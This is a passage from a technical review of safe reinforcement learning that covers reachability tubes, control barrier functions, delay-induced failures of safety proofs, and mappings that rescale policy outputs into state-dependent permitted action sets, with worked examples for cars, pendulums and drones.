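The tube is the set of states where $W\le 0$. After each step, the computation keeps the smaller of the old and new values of $W$ at every grid point, so a state added to the tube is never removed. From any state outside the tube, some control keeps the system safe for the time $T$. To protect a run of any length, the designer has to extend $T$ until the tube stops growing. The policy can take any action well away from the tube, but at the tube's edge the controller has to apply a control that keeps the system out.

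The time and memory needed to compute the tube grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 51 grid points per variable, three variables need about 133,000 grid cells and four need 6.8 million. On a workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solved a three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 222 milliseconds. Six variables would need 17.6 billion cells, or about 70 gigabytes for a single copy of $W$. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Weekly and Bayen state that their faster program does not raise it. Earlier programs took minutes to hours, so engineers computed the tube once and stored it. For small systems, the new program is fast enough to recompute the tube as the robot moves.

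### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ describes the safe region by a formula. It is positive inside the region, zero on the edge and negative outside. For a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that every state has an available action $u$ with

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

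where $\alpha$ is an increasing function and $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The system may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and may not cross. The permitted set contains all available actions that satisfy the inequality.

Take a cart that moves towards a wall at a speed $u$, which it can change instantly, and has to stay 10 metres away. If $x$ is its distance from the wall, then $\dot x=-u$ and $h=x-10$. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the inequality becomes

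$$u\le 0.5\,(x-10).$$

The speed limit is 20 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres, 1 at 12 metres and 0 at 10. If a gust pushes the cart to 8 metres, the limit is −1, so the cart has to back away at 1 metre per second or more. Ames and colleagues stress that this recovery is valuable in practice, because noise and model errors can push a real system out of a set that, in theory, it should never leave.

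A real car can't change its speed instantly, and then $h=x-10$ no longer works. The brakes change the speed $v$, which only later changes the distance, so the action does not appear in the rate of change of $h$. Subtracting the braking distance solves this:

$$h=x-10-\frac{v^2}{2b},\qquad \dot h=-v\Big(1+\frac{a}{b}\Big),$$

where $a$ is the car's acceleration. For a moving car on the edge, $\dot h\ge0$ requires $a\le-b$. The only action left is full braking, but the permitted set is not empty.

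Checking the inequality takes very little computing, and because it is linear in $u$, it also suits programs that look for the nearest permitted action. Finding $h$ is harder. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it can take time exponential in the number of state variables, and moving obstacles add to the difficulty.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) simulate a backup policy from the current state for a fixed time instead of writing down the whole set. The state counts as verified if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a small region where a simple controller provably holds the system. Only this region needs a proof in advance. A verified state always has a permitted action, the one the backup policy would take. They trained the backup policy to recover from as many states as possible. The method had no violations on a simulated quadrotor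 with ten state variables, but it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them exactly.

### What the guarantees assume

The induction covers every next state the model allows, so a hard guarantee needs a model that leaves out nothing relevant to safety. Testing the model against recordings shows only that it covers what the system has done so far. The guarantee also needs a limit on disturbances, since no set of states is safe against wind of unlimited strength.

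No realistic limit on other drivers would rule out every road accident. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which cannot ensure that nobody hits it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

The software also needs a measurement of the current state. A measurement error of known size does little harm if the designer plans for the worst case. If the sensor reports a gap of 40 metres and could be wrong by 2, the braking rule can use 38, which lowers the speed limit in the motorway example from 27.6 to 27.1 metres per second. Failing to detect a vehicle is much worse. The rule of De Cooman and colleagues covers only vehicles in the car's state vector, so a lorry that the sensors miss imposes no limit.

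Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system missed one object in 10,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million. Fog could impair both systems at once, which would make joint misses more common.

Finally, the calculation has to finish in time. One that takes 222 milliseconds is too slow for a controller that needs a new result every 100 milliseconds.

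A model-free learner can depend on a model for its limits, because "model-free" describes only how the policy learns. The check on its actions is a separate program with its own model. On the motorway, that model covers little besides braking, while the policy learns from experience when to overtake and how to keep to the target speed. The policy's experience does not correct the check, so if the assumed braking rate is wrong, more training will not fix it.

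Testing is not a practical substitute for the model either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and that the driving would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### POLICEd RL: samples instead of a model

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, manage with much less than a full model. They need a deterministic system that they can sample, such as a simulator, and a single linear constraint $Cs\le d$ on the state. The action must directly affect how fast $Cs$ changes. In front of the forbidden region they place a strip of states, the buffer, and build the policy network so that inside the buffer its output is an affine function of the state (linear plus a constant). They also estimate $\varepsilon$, the largest error that an affine model of the system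 makes there when it predicts the rate of change of $Cs$. Training then continues until every corner $v$ of the buffer satisfies

$$C f\big(v,\mu(v)\big)\le-2\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the true rate of change of the state.

At each corner, the policy thus pushes the system away from the forbidden region at a rate of at least $2\varepsilon$. The affine model is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so it predicts a push of at least $\varepsilon$ at the corners. Because the model and policy are both affine in the buffer, the model predicts the same minimum everywhere between them. The real system differs from the model by at most $\varepsilon$, so it never moves towards the forbidden region while in the buffer. In discrete time, the buffer must also be too wide to cross in one step. For example, suppose a point moves up by at most 0.1 per step and must not cross a line at height 0.7 from below. The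 buffer runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Because this system is linear, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the policy only has to avoid moving the point upwards at the buffer's four corners.

The guarantee begins only when training has met the condition at every corner, which may never happen. Until then the policy can violate the constraint, so the constraint is not hard during training. Once trained, a policy for a simulated robot arm with seven joints had no violations in 500 test episodes and reached its target in 93.4% of them. TD3 with the same penalties but no buffer respected the constraint in 28.4% of episodes.

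The method takes a lot of computation for large systems because a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, which means 1,024 for the arm's ten state variables and over a million for twenty. The method also estimates $\varepsilon$ from samples, which may miss the worst point. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

### How half a second causes a crash

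A car that follows the motorway rule can still crash, even though the safety proof is valid, if the proof's assumptions are false. In the earlier example, the rule allows a car 40 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 metres per second to drive at 27.6 metres per second, on the assumption that it reacts instantly and brakes as hard as the leader.

Suppose the follower is driving exactly at the limit when the leader brakes fully, and the follower's brakes take half a second to act. The leader takes 33.3 metres to stop, so the follower has 73.3 metres in which to stop. It travels 13.8 metres before its brakes act and would need another 63.3 after that, 77.1 in all. That is 3.8 metres more than it has, so it hits the stationary leader at about 6.7 metres per second (24 kilometres per hour).

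The proof fails at the claim that full braking keeps the eventual gap constant. During the delay, only the leader is slowing down, so the eventual gap shrinks at the follower's full speed of 27.6 metres per second, and the 10-metre margin is gone after 0.36 seconds. The enforcement software could still be working perfectly, because it limits the commanded speed and the error is in how the car responds. Every command can be within its limit until about a second before impact, after which no speed satisfies the rule.

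### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to include the delay in the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, their set of rules for self-driving cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the worst case behind their safe distance. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time while the lead car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car must still have room to stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that without a response time, no real car could carry out the strategy. If $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_F$ the braking it can rely on and $b_L$ the leader's hardest braking, the gap has to be at least

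$$\rho v_F+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_F+a\rho)^2}{2b_F}-\frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}.$$

With a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the same 10-metre margin, the limit in the example falls from 27.6 to 23.8 metres per second. If the follower can also rely on braking at only 5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 21.8. To follow a leader at a steady 20 metres per second, the car needs a gap of 24 metres with the delay, or 31 with the delay and the weaker brakes, compared with 10 under the original rule. Larger margins also conflict with the advice of Oh and colleagues to train with the most permissive filter available.

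When observations arrive late, the software has only a past state to work from, so a different method is needed. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes the last observed state and the actions sent since then, computes every state that could have resulted, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In a driving simulator, the car avoided collisions in every intersection scenario tested, but it braked earlier, and often for dangers that never materialised.

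Computing the permitted actions took 13 seconds for a delay of one step (half a second) and 167 seconds for a delay of three steps. In a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, a three-step delay reduced the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and increased the number of corrections from 90.9 to 122 per 2,000 steps. In simulations with pedestrians, the car occasionally reached states with no permitted action, because the model rounds positions and speeds to a grid. No run violated the safety specification, but the safety proof no longer applied in those states. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the method to shields that act before the policy chooses an action.

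Recent work on inaccurate models is promising but has not solved the problem. Weekly and Bayen propose recomputing the reachable tube whenever the wind or road surface changes, but have not yet compared this with using a stored tube under changing conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a wrong model can make a safety correction push in the wrong direction. It proposes a network that learns how safe each action is in each state. This is less sensitive to model error, but the network's estimates can also be wrong, so it does not give a hard guarantee alone. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their shield handled differences between simulation and reality without further training, though only in grid worlds.

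Another repair is to check the model while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares each observed transition with the model's prediction. If the designer supplies several candidate models, the guarantee holds as long as one of them is always correct. On the motorway, a monitor could detect the half-second delay the first time the car brakes gently, long before an emergency. The car then needs a safe way to respond, such as dropping back. But a monitor can't test everything in advance. For example, it can't confirm that the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared until the car has to brake that hard.

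## Rescaling the output into a permitted interval

When the permitted set is an interval, the designer can map the network's whole output range onto it. Behind the lorry, outputs from −1 to 1 then cover speeds from 0 to 18 metres per second, and no output corresponds to a forbidden speed. De Cooman and colleagues use a policy that produces a normalised action $\tilde a$, which always lies between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula that maps it into the interval from $a_l(s)$ to $a_u(s)$. The formula treats each component of the action separately, so the limit on one component cannot depend on the value of another.

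### Keeping the normalised action in range

A hyperbolic tangent in the last layer keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, but training also needs random exploration, which could push an action out of this range. With an output of 0.8 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of the samples exceed 1. Clipping would turn all of these into exactly 1. De Cooman and colleagues instead use a truncated Gaussian, which cuts the bell curve off at −1 and 1 and scales up the rest so that the total probability is 1 again:

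$$\tilde\pi(\tilde a|s)=\frac{\varphi\big((\tilde a-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{\sigma\big[\Phi\big((1-\mu)/\sigma\big)-\Phi\big((-1-\mu)/\sigma\big)\big]},\qquad -1\le\tilde a\le 1.$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, $\mu$ is the output of the hyperbolic tangent, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the example, the most probable action is still 0.8, but the average action falls to 0.67 because only the upper tail is missing.

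In TD3, the network outputs only $\mu(s)$. During training, the software samples the normalised action from the truncated Gaussian around $\mu(s)$, with a spread that shrinks over time. After training, it uses $\mu(s)$ itself. In SAC, the network outputs both $\mu(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$. The software again samples during training and afterwards uses the most probable value, $\mu(s)$.

SAC also has to know how a sampled action would move if the network changed $\mu$ or $\sigma$ slightly. With an ordinary Gaussian this is easy, because a sample is $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ drawn separately. That formula fails for the truncated version, so De Cooman and colleagues use implicit differentiation. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the truncated Gaussian, holding $F$ constant gives

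$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{\partial F/\partial\mu}{\tilde\pi(\tilde a|s)},$$

and likewise for $\sigma$. A common alternative draws from an ordinary Gaussian and applies the hyperbolic tangent to the sample. De Cooman and colleagues consider this workable too, and chose truncation so that TD3 and SAC would use the same distribution.

### Which action the learner remembers

The replay buffer stores the normalised action, so each entry is $(s,\tilde a,r,s')$. The critic learns the return that follows an output, such as 0.8, in a given state, but receives no explicit information about the speed that output produced. The learning algorithm therefore treats the map as part of the environment.

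Krasowski and colleagues warn that storing the executed action instead makes learning inconsistent, because rescaling changes every action whenever the permitted set is smaller than the full range. Behind the lorry, an output of 0.8 produces a speed of 16.2 metres per second, which corresponds to 0.08 on the open-road scale. If the buffer stored 0.08, the critic would be trained on 0.08 but evaluated at 0.8 when the actor is updated. Storing the executed action is sound only if the actor's output also passes through the map before it reaches the critic. The map is then part of the policy, and the gradient passes through it. De Cooman and colleagues mention this option for differentiable maps but leave it for future work.

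### Three maps

The linear map spreads the outputs evenly over the interval:

$$a=a_l(s)+\frac{a_u(s)-a_l(s)}{2}\,(\tilde a+1).$$

The other two maps have an anchor, a fixed action $a_0$ that always corresponds to the same output. With that output at 0, and with $L=a_0-a_l(s)$ and $U=a_u(s)-a_0$ as the distances from the anchor to the two bounds, the piecewise linear map is

$$a=\begin{cases}a_0+L\,\tilde a & \tilde a<0\\ a_0+U\,\tilde a & \tilde a\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

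This has a kink at the anchor. The hyperbolic map passes through the same three points smoothly:

$$a=a_0+\frac{2LU\,\tilde a}{(L+U)-(U-L)\,\tilde a}.$$

For bounds of −2 and 5 and an anchor of 0, the hyperbolic map becomes $20\tilde a/(7-3\tilde a)$, and the three maps give these actions:

| Normalised action | Linear | Piecewise linear | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.18 |
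| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the anchor lies exactly halfway between the bounds, all three maps are the same.

An anchor can matter when a system has a resting point that the policy should hold. A pendulum standing still and upright needs a torque of zero. Suppose the torque bounds there are −2 and 5. Under the linear map, an output of 0 gives a torque of 1.5 and tips the pendulum over, so the network has to output −0.43 to hold it still. If the bounds change to −2 and 2 a moment later, the right output changes to 0. With an anchor at zero torque, an output of 0 is right in both cases. The network still has to learn to produce that output, so an anchor alone does not guarantee stability.

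The anchor has to lie inside the permitted interval in every state, but no fixed anchor can do so under the bounds in the pendulum and lander experiments. Near the top, the pendulum's permitted torques are sometimes −2 to −1.9 and sometimes 1.9 to 2, and no fixed torque lies in both. The lander's side engines have the same problem. With an anchor of 0 and bounds of 0.51 and 1, the piecewise formula would turn an output of 0 into an action of 0, which is forbidden. For the limits to hold, the anchor must have moved with the bounds in these tests, but the paper does not state how.

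*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) uses an anchor that changes with the state. The anchor is the action $Kx$ of a linear controller that keeps the state $x$ inside a control invariant set. The paper's gauge map sends a network output of 0 to this action and stretches all other outputs towards the edges of the permitted set. In one dimension this is the piecewise linear map with $a_0=Kx$. For bounds of −2 and 5 and a controller action of 1, an output of 0.5 gives 3 and an output of −0.5 gives −0.5. Inside the invariant set, the anchor always lies strictly between the bounds. The best policy of this form does at least as well as the linear controller, because a network that outputs 0 in every state reproduces that controller.

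### Why the decision problem stays intact

Each of these maps is one-to-one, so every permitted action corresponds to exactly one normalised action. Writing the map as $a=m_s(\tilde a)$, one can define a new decision problem in which the agent chooses $\tilde a$ and the next state follows the probabilities

$$\tilde P(s'|s,\tilde a)=P\big(s'|s,m_s(\tilde a)\big),$$

with rewards translated in the same way. The best policy for this problem, passed through the map, is the best policy for the original problem among those that respect the bounds. The learning algorithm therefore needs no changes, and any guarantee it has for ordinary problems carries over.

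De Cooman and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem whose original actions run from 0 to 1. In one state the bounds are 0.4 and 0.8, so the linear map turns the original range into normalised actions from −3 to 2, of which the policy can produce only those between −1 and 1. One transition from this state needs an action of at most 0.4, so the bounds remove it except at exactly 0.4. All other transitions work as before.

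The first of the argument's two conditions is that the interval has nonzero width and the anchor lies strictly inside it. For example, if a car's speed range starts at 0 and the anchor is also 0, the piecewise map sends every negative policy output to a speed of 0, so it is no longer one-to-one.

The policy must also observe everything that determines the bounds. Suppose the software that sets the speed limit uses a radar whose readings the network doesn't receive. The same output in the same observed state could then produce 16 metres per second at one moment and 25 at the next, and this difference would appear as randomness in the critic's training data. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by giving the network the bounds as extra inputs. Its network, ConstraintNet, uses a softmax to produce two weights that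 add up to 1, and the action is the weighted average of the two ends of the interval. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on −2 and 5, the action is 3.25, the same as a normalised 0.5 gives under the linear map. In one dimension the two designs are equivalent, because a softmax over two numbers is a shifted and rescaled hyperbolic tangent of half their difference.

Even when the state determines the bounds, the network has to learn how they change the action that each output produces. To hold a speed of 15 metres per second, it must output 0.67 under a limit of 18, 0.5 under a limit of 20 and 0 under a limit of 30. Bounds that change abruptly are harder to learn. In the lunar lander, an output of −0.2 normally leaves the main engine off, but once the craft descends too fast, the linear map turns the same output into 70% power.

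### Densities, entropy and gradients in narrow intervals

A map that stretches a range of outputs thins out the probability over it. The density of the executed action is

$$\pi(a|s)=\tilde\pi\big(m_s^{-1}(a)\,\big|\,s\big)\left|\frac{d\,m_s^{-1}(a)}{da}\right|.$$

Suppose an untrained policy picks normalised actions uniformly, with density 0.5. For bounds of −2 and 5, the linear map gives executed actions a density of 0.14 throughout, while the piecewise map gives 0.25 below the anchor and 0.1 above it. The policy therefore executes negative actions half the time under the piecewise map, compared with 29% of the time under the linear map, so the choice of map affects what the learner explores first.

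The change in density also affects SAC's entropy bonus. Under the linear map,

$$H(a)=H(\tilde a)+\ln\frac{a_u(s)-a_l(s)}{2}.$$

The entropy of the executed action is at most the logarithm of the interval's width, so it falls without limit as the interval narrows. The maximum is 0.69 for a width of 2 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1. SAC usually adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus, $\alpha$, to keep the entropy near a target, commonly −1 for a single action component. If SAC measured the entropy of the torque, no policy could reach this target when the pendulum's bounds allow only torques from 1.9 to 2.

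*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes how a narrow action interval can put SAC's standard entropy target out of reach. For actions between −0.005 and 0.005, the highest possible entropy is about −4.6 (the paper prints −2, which is the logarithm to base 10). Since the policy cannot reach the target, $\alpha$, the weight on the entropy bonus, grows without limit and the bonus outweighs the reward. In control tasks with a reduced action range, the standard target led to very high values of $\alpha$ and learning failed. SAC normally uses one $\alpha$ for all states, so a few states with narrow intervals do less damage than a run that stays in such states.

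An unadjusted bonus also favours states with many options. In an example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, a policy can either finish directly or pass through a state with $n$ equivalent actions, for the same reward. With the entropy bonus, it finishes directly with a probability of only $1/(n+1)$, or 10% for nine actions. When they divide the bonus in each state by its possible range there, the probability is one third for any $n$. A car whose bonus depended on the entropy of its actual speed would have a similar bias. The maximum entropy is 0.51 higher on the open road than behind the lorry, so the car could increase its bonus by avoiding lorries even when this did not help it drive.

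The method of De Cooman and colleagues avoids both problems because it measures entropy on the normalised action. The maximum is then $\ln 2\approx0.69$ in every state, however narrow the interval, so the policy can always reach the usual entropy target.

The gradient of the critic, however, does depend on the width. By the chain rule, for the linear map,

$$\frac{\partial\tilde Q}{\partial\tilde a}=\frac{a_u(s)-a_l(s)}{2}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a},$$

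where $\tilde Q$ is the critic's value as a function of the normalised action. The factor is 15 on the open road, 9 behind the lorry and 0.05 when the pendulum has a range of only 0.1. A narrow interval thus weakens the signal about which action is better, while the entropy bonus stays as strong as before. SAC's ideal policy gives each normalised action a density proportional to $\exp(\tilde Q/\alpha)$. If the value rises by 1 per unit of torque and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the top of an interval of width 2 is about 22,000 times as probable as the bottom. For a width of 0.1, it is only 1.6 times as probable. SAC therefore explores a narrow interval almost uniformly. This does little harm as long as the actions in it have similar values.

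If the two bounds coincide, as when a car's only permitted action is full braking, the map is constant and its gradient is zero. The executed action is still correct, but the network's output doesn't affect it, so the network has nothing to learn in that state.

A milder problem is that learning slows down near the ends of the interval. Behind a lorry, the best speed is often the highest one permitted, but the hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 without reaching it, and its slope is only 0.02 at an output of 0.99. The loss in speed is small, because at that output the car already drives at 17.9 of the permitted 18 metres per second.

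### What the experiments found

De Cooman and colleagues tested bounded policies in three simulated tasks, with ten random seeds per experiment. They evaluated the policies at intervals during training, with five test runs per seed in the motorway task and ten in the pendulum and lander tasks.

The motorway policies used TD3 with an added term that rewards smooth driving. One used the linear map, another used the piecewise linear map, and a third had no bounds and learned only from penalties. A run lasted 5,000 steps unless the car crashed. The two bounded policies never crashed and converged after about 200,000 steps. The unbounded policy took about 800,000 steps to converge and still crashed occasionally.

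The fourfold difference in training time shows how much of the unbounded policy's training went into learning not to crash. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence of safety on real roads, because the other vehicles followed fixed, deterministic rules that imitate simple human driving.

In the pendulum task, all the policies used SAC and solved the problem within 50,000 steps, with no significant difference between the maps. The steadying bounds did not speed up convergence, partly because ordinary SAC solves the task so easily that little time could be saved. The bounds meant to keep the pendulum off its right-hand side slightly reduced return but worked as intended. The unbounded policy used both sides about equally, whereas the bounded policy was on the right side only when building up swing or leaving after starting there.

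The lander was a harder task, with 500,000 training steps, and the bounds helped more. They reduced crashes and, with all three maps, gave higher returns early in training. Policies with the linear and piecewise linear maps also converged sooner than the unbounded policy, but those with the hyperbolic map did not. The paper does not explain this difference. The hyperbolic map's uneven slope may be part of the reason. When the anchor is 0.1 above the lower bound and 5 below the upper one, an output of 0.5 produces an action only 0.19 above the anchor, and an output of 0.9 produces one only 1.3 above it, so outputs between 0.9 and 1 cover most of the interval.

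These experiments compare bounded policies only with unbounded ones. They show that limits help, but not whether rescaling is a better way to enforce them than projection or replacement. The code published with the paper, *State-dependent action bounds* (dcbr), has an option for clipping, which is the same as projection in one dimension, but the paper reports no results for it.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control*, Keck, Zöllner and colleagues (2021) calculated a safe interval of accelerations for each state from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, legal standards and the vehicle's own limits. They compared ConstraintNet with an unconstrained network and with two forms of clipping, one applied after the network and one built into it. The safe intervals prevented collisions, and ConstraintNet performed best. Its map is equivalent to linear rescaling, so this is some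 evidence for rescaling over clipping, at least for following another vehicle.

Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, compared the linear map with penalties on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The task was to move all the joints as fast as possible within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. At each decision, their software calculated the range of accelerations that would leave at least one valid choice at every later decision, and a network trained with PPO picked a point in that range. They then ran 1,000 trajectories with each trained network. At 240 decisions per second, the results were:

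| Method | Average joint speed (limit = 1) | Trajectories with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rescaling | 0.91 | 0.0% |
| Reward reduced gradually above half the limit | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Reward set to zero at a violation | 0.71 | 52.7% |

The best possible average speed was 0.92. Penalties should work poorly on this task, because the fastest motion runs along the limits. Rescaling let the robot move along the limits without crossing them, while the gradual penalty discouraged it from going near them. At 20 decisions per second, rescaling still had no violations and reached an average speed of 0.88.

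Tabas and Zhang also report better results than with penalties. They trained their controller with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, to keep the frequency steady in a simulated power grid. It cost less to run than linear controllers with the same safety guarantee. Unlike De Cooman and colleagues, they treat the map as part of the policy, so training can use the map's slope directly instead of estimating the map's effect from data.

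### Who was first

In November 2020, Kiemel and Kröger published a linear map from the interval −1 to 1 onto a state-dependent range, with a trained policy and an explicit safety guarantee. When De Cooman and colleagues presented the same map in 2022, they claimed too broadly that they were, to the best of their knowledge, the first to apply state-dependent action bounds.

Closely related designs are older still. Brosowsky and colleagues proposed ConstraintNet in March 2020 and described how to train it with TD3 as a vehicle-following controller, but reported no reinforcement learning results until the cruise-control study a year later. Also in March 2020, Zheng, Shi and colleagues presented a policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* that learns weights for the corners of the safe set and outputs the weighted average. For an interval, the corners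 are the two bounds. The gauge map of Tabas and Zhang followed in October 2021.

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues similarly called their linear map the first formulation of masking for continuous actions, but their own survey lists the cruise-control study and the work of Tabas and Zhang under masking. Their map is also less general than the earlier versions because it requires the permitted interval to have the same centre as the full range. If the full range is −2 to 2 and the safe torques are −1 to 2, their map can use only −1 to 1.

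The work of De Cooman and colleagues does seem new in its hyperbolic map, its comparison of three maps and its use of truncated Gaussians to keep exploration inside the bounds in both TD3 and SAC.

### Several separate intervals

All these maps assume that the permitted actions form a single interval. A robot with an obstacle straight ahead may be able to steer 10 to 30 degrees to the left or right, but not by less than 10 degrees. Any continuous map from the range −1 to 1 that covers both intervals must also cover the gap between them. De Cooman and colleagues list extending their method to several intervals as future work.

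A designer could split the output range in two and assign negative outputs to the left and the others to the right. The map is still one-to-one, so the decision problem is unchanged, but the map is now discontinuous at zero. Changing the output from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the steering from 10.2 degrees left to 10.2 degrees right, so a little noise near zero could make the robot switch sides at every step. A policy that has settled on the left also gets no gradient toward the right, even if the right is better, because the critic's slope at the current output reflects only the effect of small changes on the left.

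*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a related difficulty that arises even without a map. Neural networks for continuous control normally vary their output smoothly with the state. If a car slightly to the left of an obstacle should pass on the left, and one slightly to the right should pass on the right, a smooth policy must steer somewhere in between for some starting position and may drive straight into the obstacle. The paper concludes that any continuous policy in such a situation violates the constraint for some starting states, whichever safe learning method produced it.

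The natural remedy is to choose the interval first, then a point inside it. The master's thesis *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) presents two methods of this kind that handle any number of intervals. They build on ConstraintNet and on parameterised reinforcement learning, in which one network proposes a continuous value for each of several discrete options and another rates the resulting pairs. For a robot facing an obstacle, the options would be left and right, and the continuous value would be the steering angle.

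Grams tested the methods on an agent that moves among obstacles by choosing a direction at each step. The software supplied the permitted intervals separately from the observation, so the same observation could come with different limits. The comparison included penalties, projection, random replacement, continuous rescaling and a version with a finite list of directions. When the obstacles were present during training, the best choice among projection, masking and a new variant of TD3 seemed to depend on the task.

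When the obstacles appeared only after training, masking a finite list of directions was the only effective method. Rescaling has a weakness here because new bounds change the meaning of outputs that the network has already learned. Suppose a network trained on directions from −90 to 90 degrees outputs 0.2, which means 18 degrees. If an obstacle then leaves only −90 to −10 degrees, the linear map turns the same output into −42 degrees, although −10 is available and much closer to the intended course. With masking, the critic has already rated every direction on the list, so the agent can take the highest-rated one that remains.

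## Permitted sets in several coupled dimensions

Seen from the side, a quadrotor drone has two rotors. Their combined thrust lifts the drone, and a difference between their thrusts makes it rotate. In a simulation by Stolz and colleagues, each thrust can range from 6.83 to 8.59 newtons. Suppose the drone must not start rotating quickly, so the two thrusts may differ by at most 0.2 newtons. The total can still range from 13.66 to 17.18 newtons, as long as the two thrusts change together. On a graph with one thrust on each axis, the permitted set is a narrow diagonal strip.

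Rescaling each thrust separately requires one interval per rotor, and every combination of values from the two intervals must lie in the strip. The widths of the intervals can then add up to at most 0.4 newtons. That is also the most the total thrust can vary, compared with 3.52 newtons otherwise. When Stolz and colleagues restricted this drone to separate intervals, their software often found no valid set.

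The power cap on the simulated walker, $\lVert a\rVert_2\le 1$, causes the same problem. With separate intervals of equal width, the action for each of the six joints could range only from −0.41 to 0.41, which leaves about 6% of the permitted combinations.

### Polytopes and zonotopes

A polytope is a convex region with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube. A list of linear inequalities describes it, one for each side:

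$$\{a: Ma\le b\}.$$

The zonotopes used in reachability analysis are polytopes of a special kind, defined by a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$:

$$\{c+G\beta:\ -1\le\beta_i\le 1\}.$$

The columns of $G$ are called generators. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so the triangle of permitted actions for two motors on one power supply is a polytope but not a zonotope. The largest zonotope inside the triangle covers two thirds of its area.

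Stolz and colleagues fix the directions of the generators in advance. In each state of the quadrotor tasks, their software lengthens the generators as far as it can while keeping every possible next state in a control invariant set.

A small example is enough to compare the methods. The full range is the square in which $a_1$ and $a_2$ each run from −1 to 1, and the permitted set is the diamond $|a_1|+|a_2|\le 1$. The policy outputs (0.8, 0.4), which is forbidden because 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 is greater than 1.

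### Scaling along a ray

The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues draws a ray from the centre $c$ of the permitted set through the proposed action $a$. It measures the distance along the ray to the edge of the permitted set, $\lambda_{A(s)}$, and to the edge of the full range, $\lambda_{\text{full}}$. The executed action is

$$a'=c+\frac{\lambda_{A(s)}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

In the example, the ray leaves the diamond at (0.67, 0.33) and the square at (1, 0.5). The ratio of the distances is two thirds, so the executed action is (0.53, 0.27). The gauge map of Tabas and Zhang works in much the same way and uses a linear controller's action as its centre.

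The mask is one-to-one. Two rays meet only at the centre, and along any single ray the mask multiplies all distances by the same number. For this reason PPO needs no new gradient formula. The mask changes the probability density by a factor that does not depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi'_\theta(a'|s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s),$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy after masking. For PPO, it therefore makes no difference whether the designer treats the mask as part of the policy or part of the environment.

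The mask changes what an untrained policy explores. Towards the corners of the diamond, where it touches the square, the mask leaves actions unchanged. Towards the corners of the square, it halves their distance from the centre, which makes them four times as dense. Proposals must also lie inside the full range, because the mask would otherwise produce forbidden actions, such as turning (1.2, 0.6) into (0.8, 0.4).

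Most of the computation goes into finding the edge of the permitted set. For a polytope, each inequality gives a distance directly. For a zonotope, the software has to solve a linear program for every action, which takes time polynomial in the number of action dimensions.

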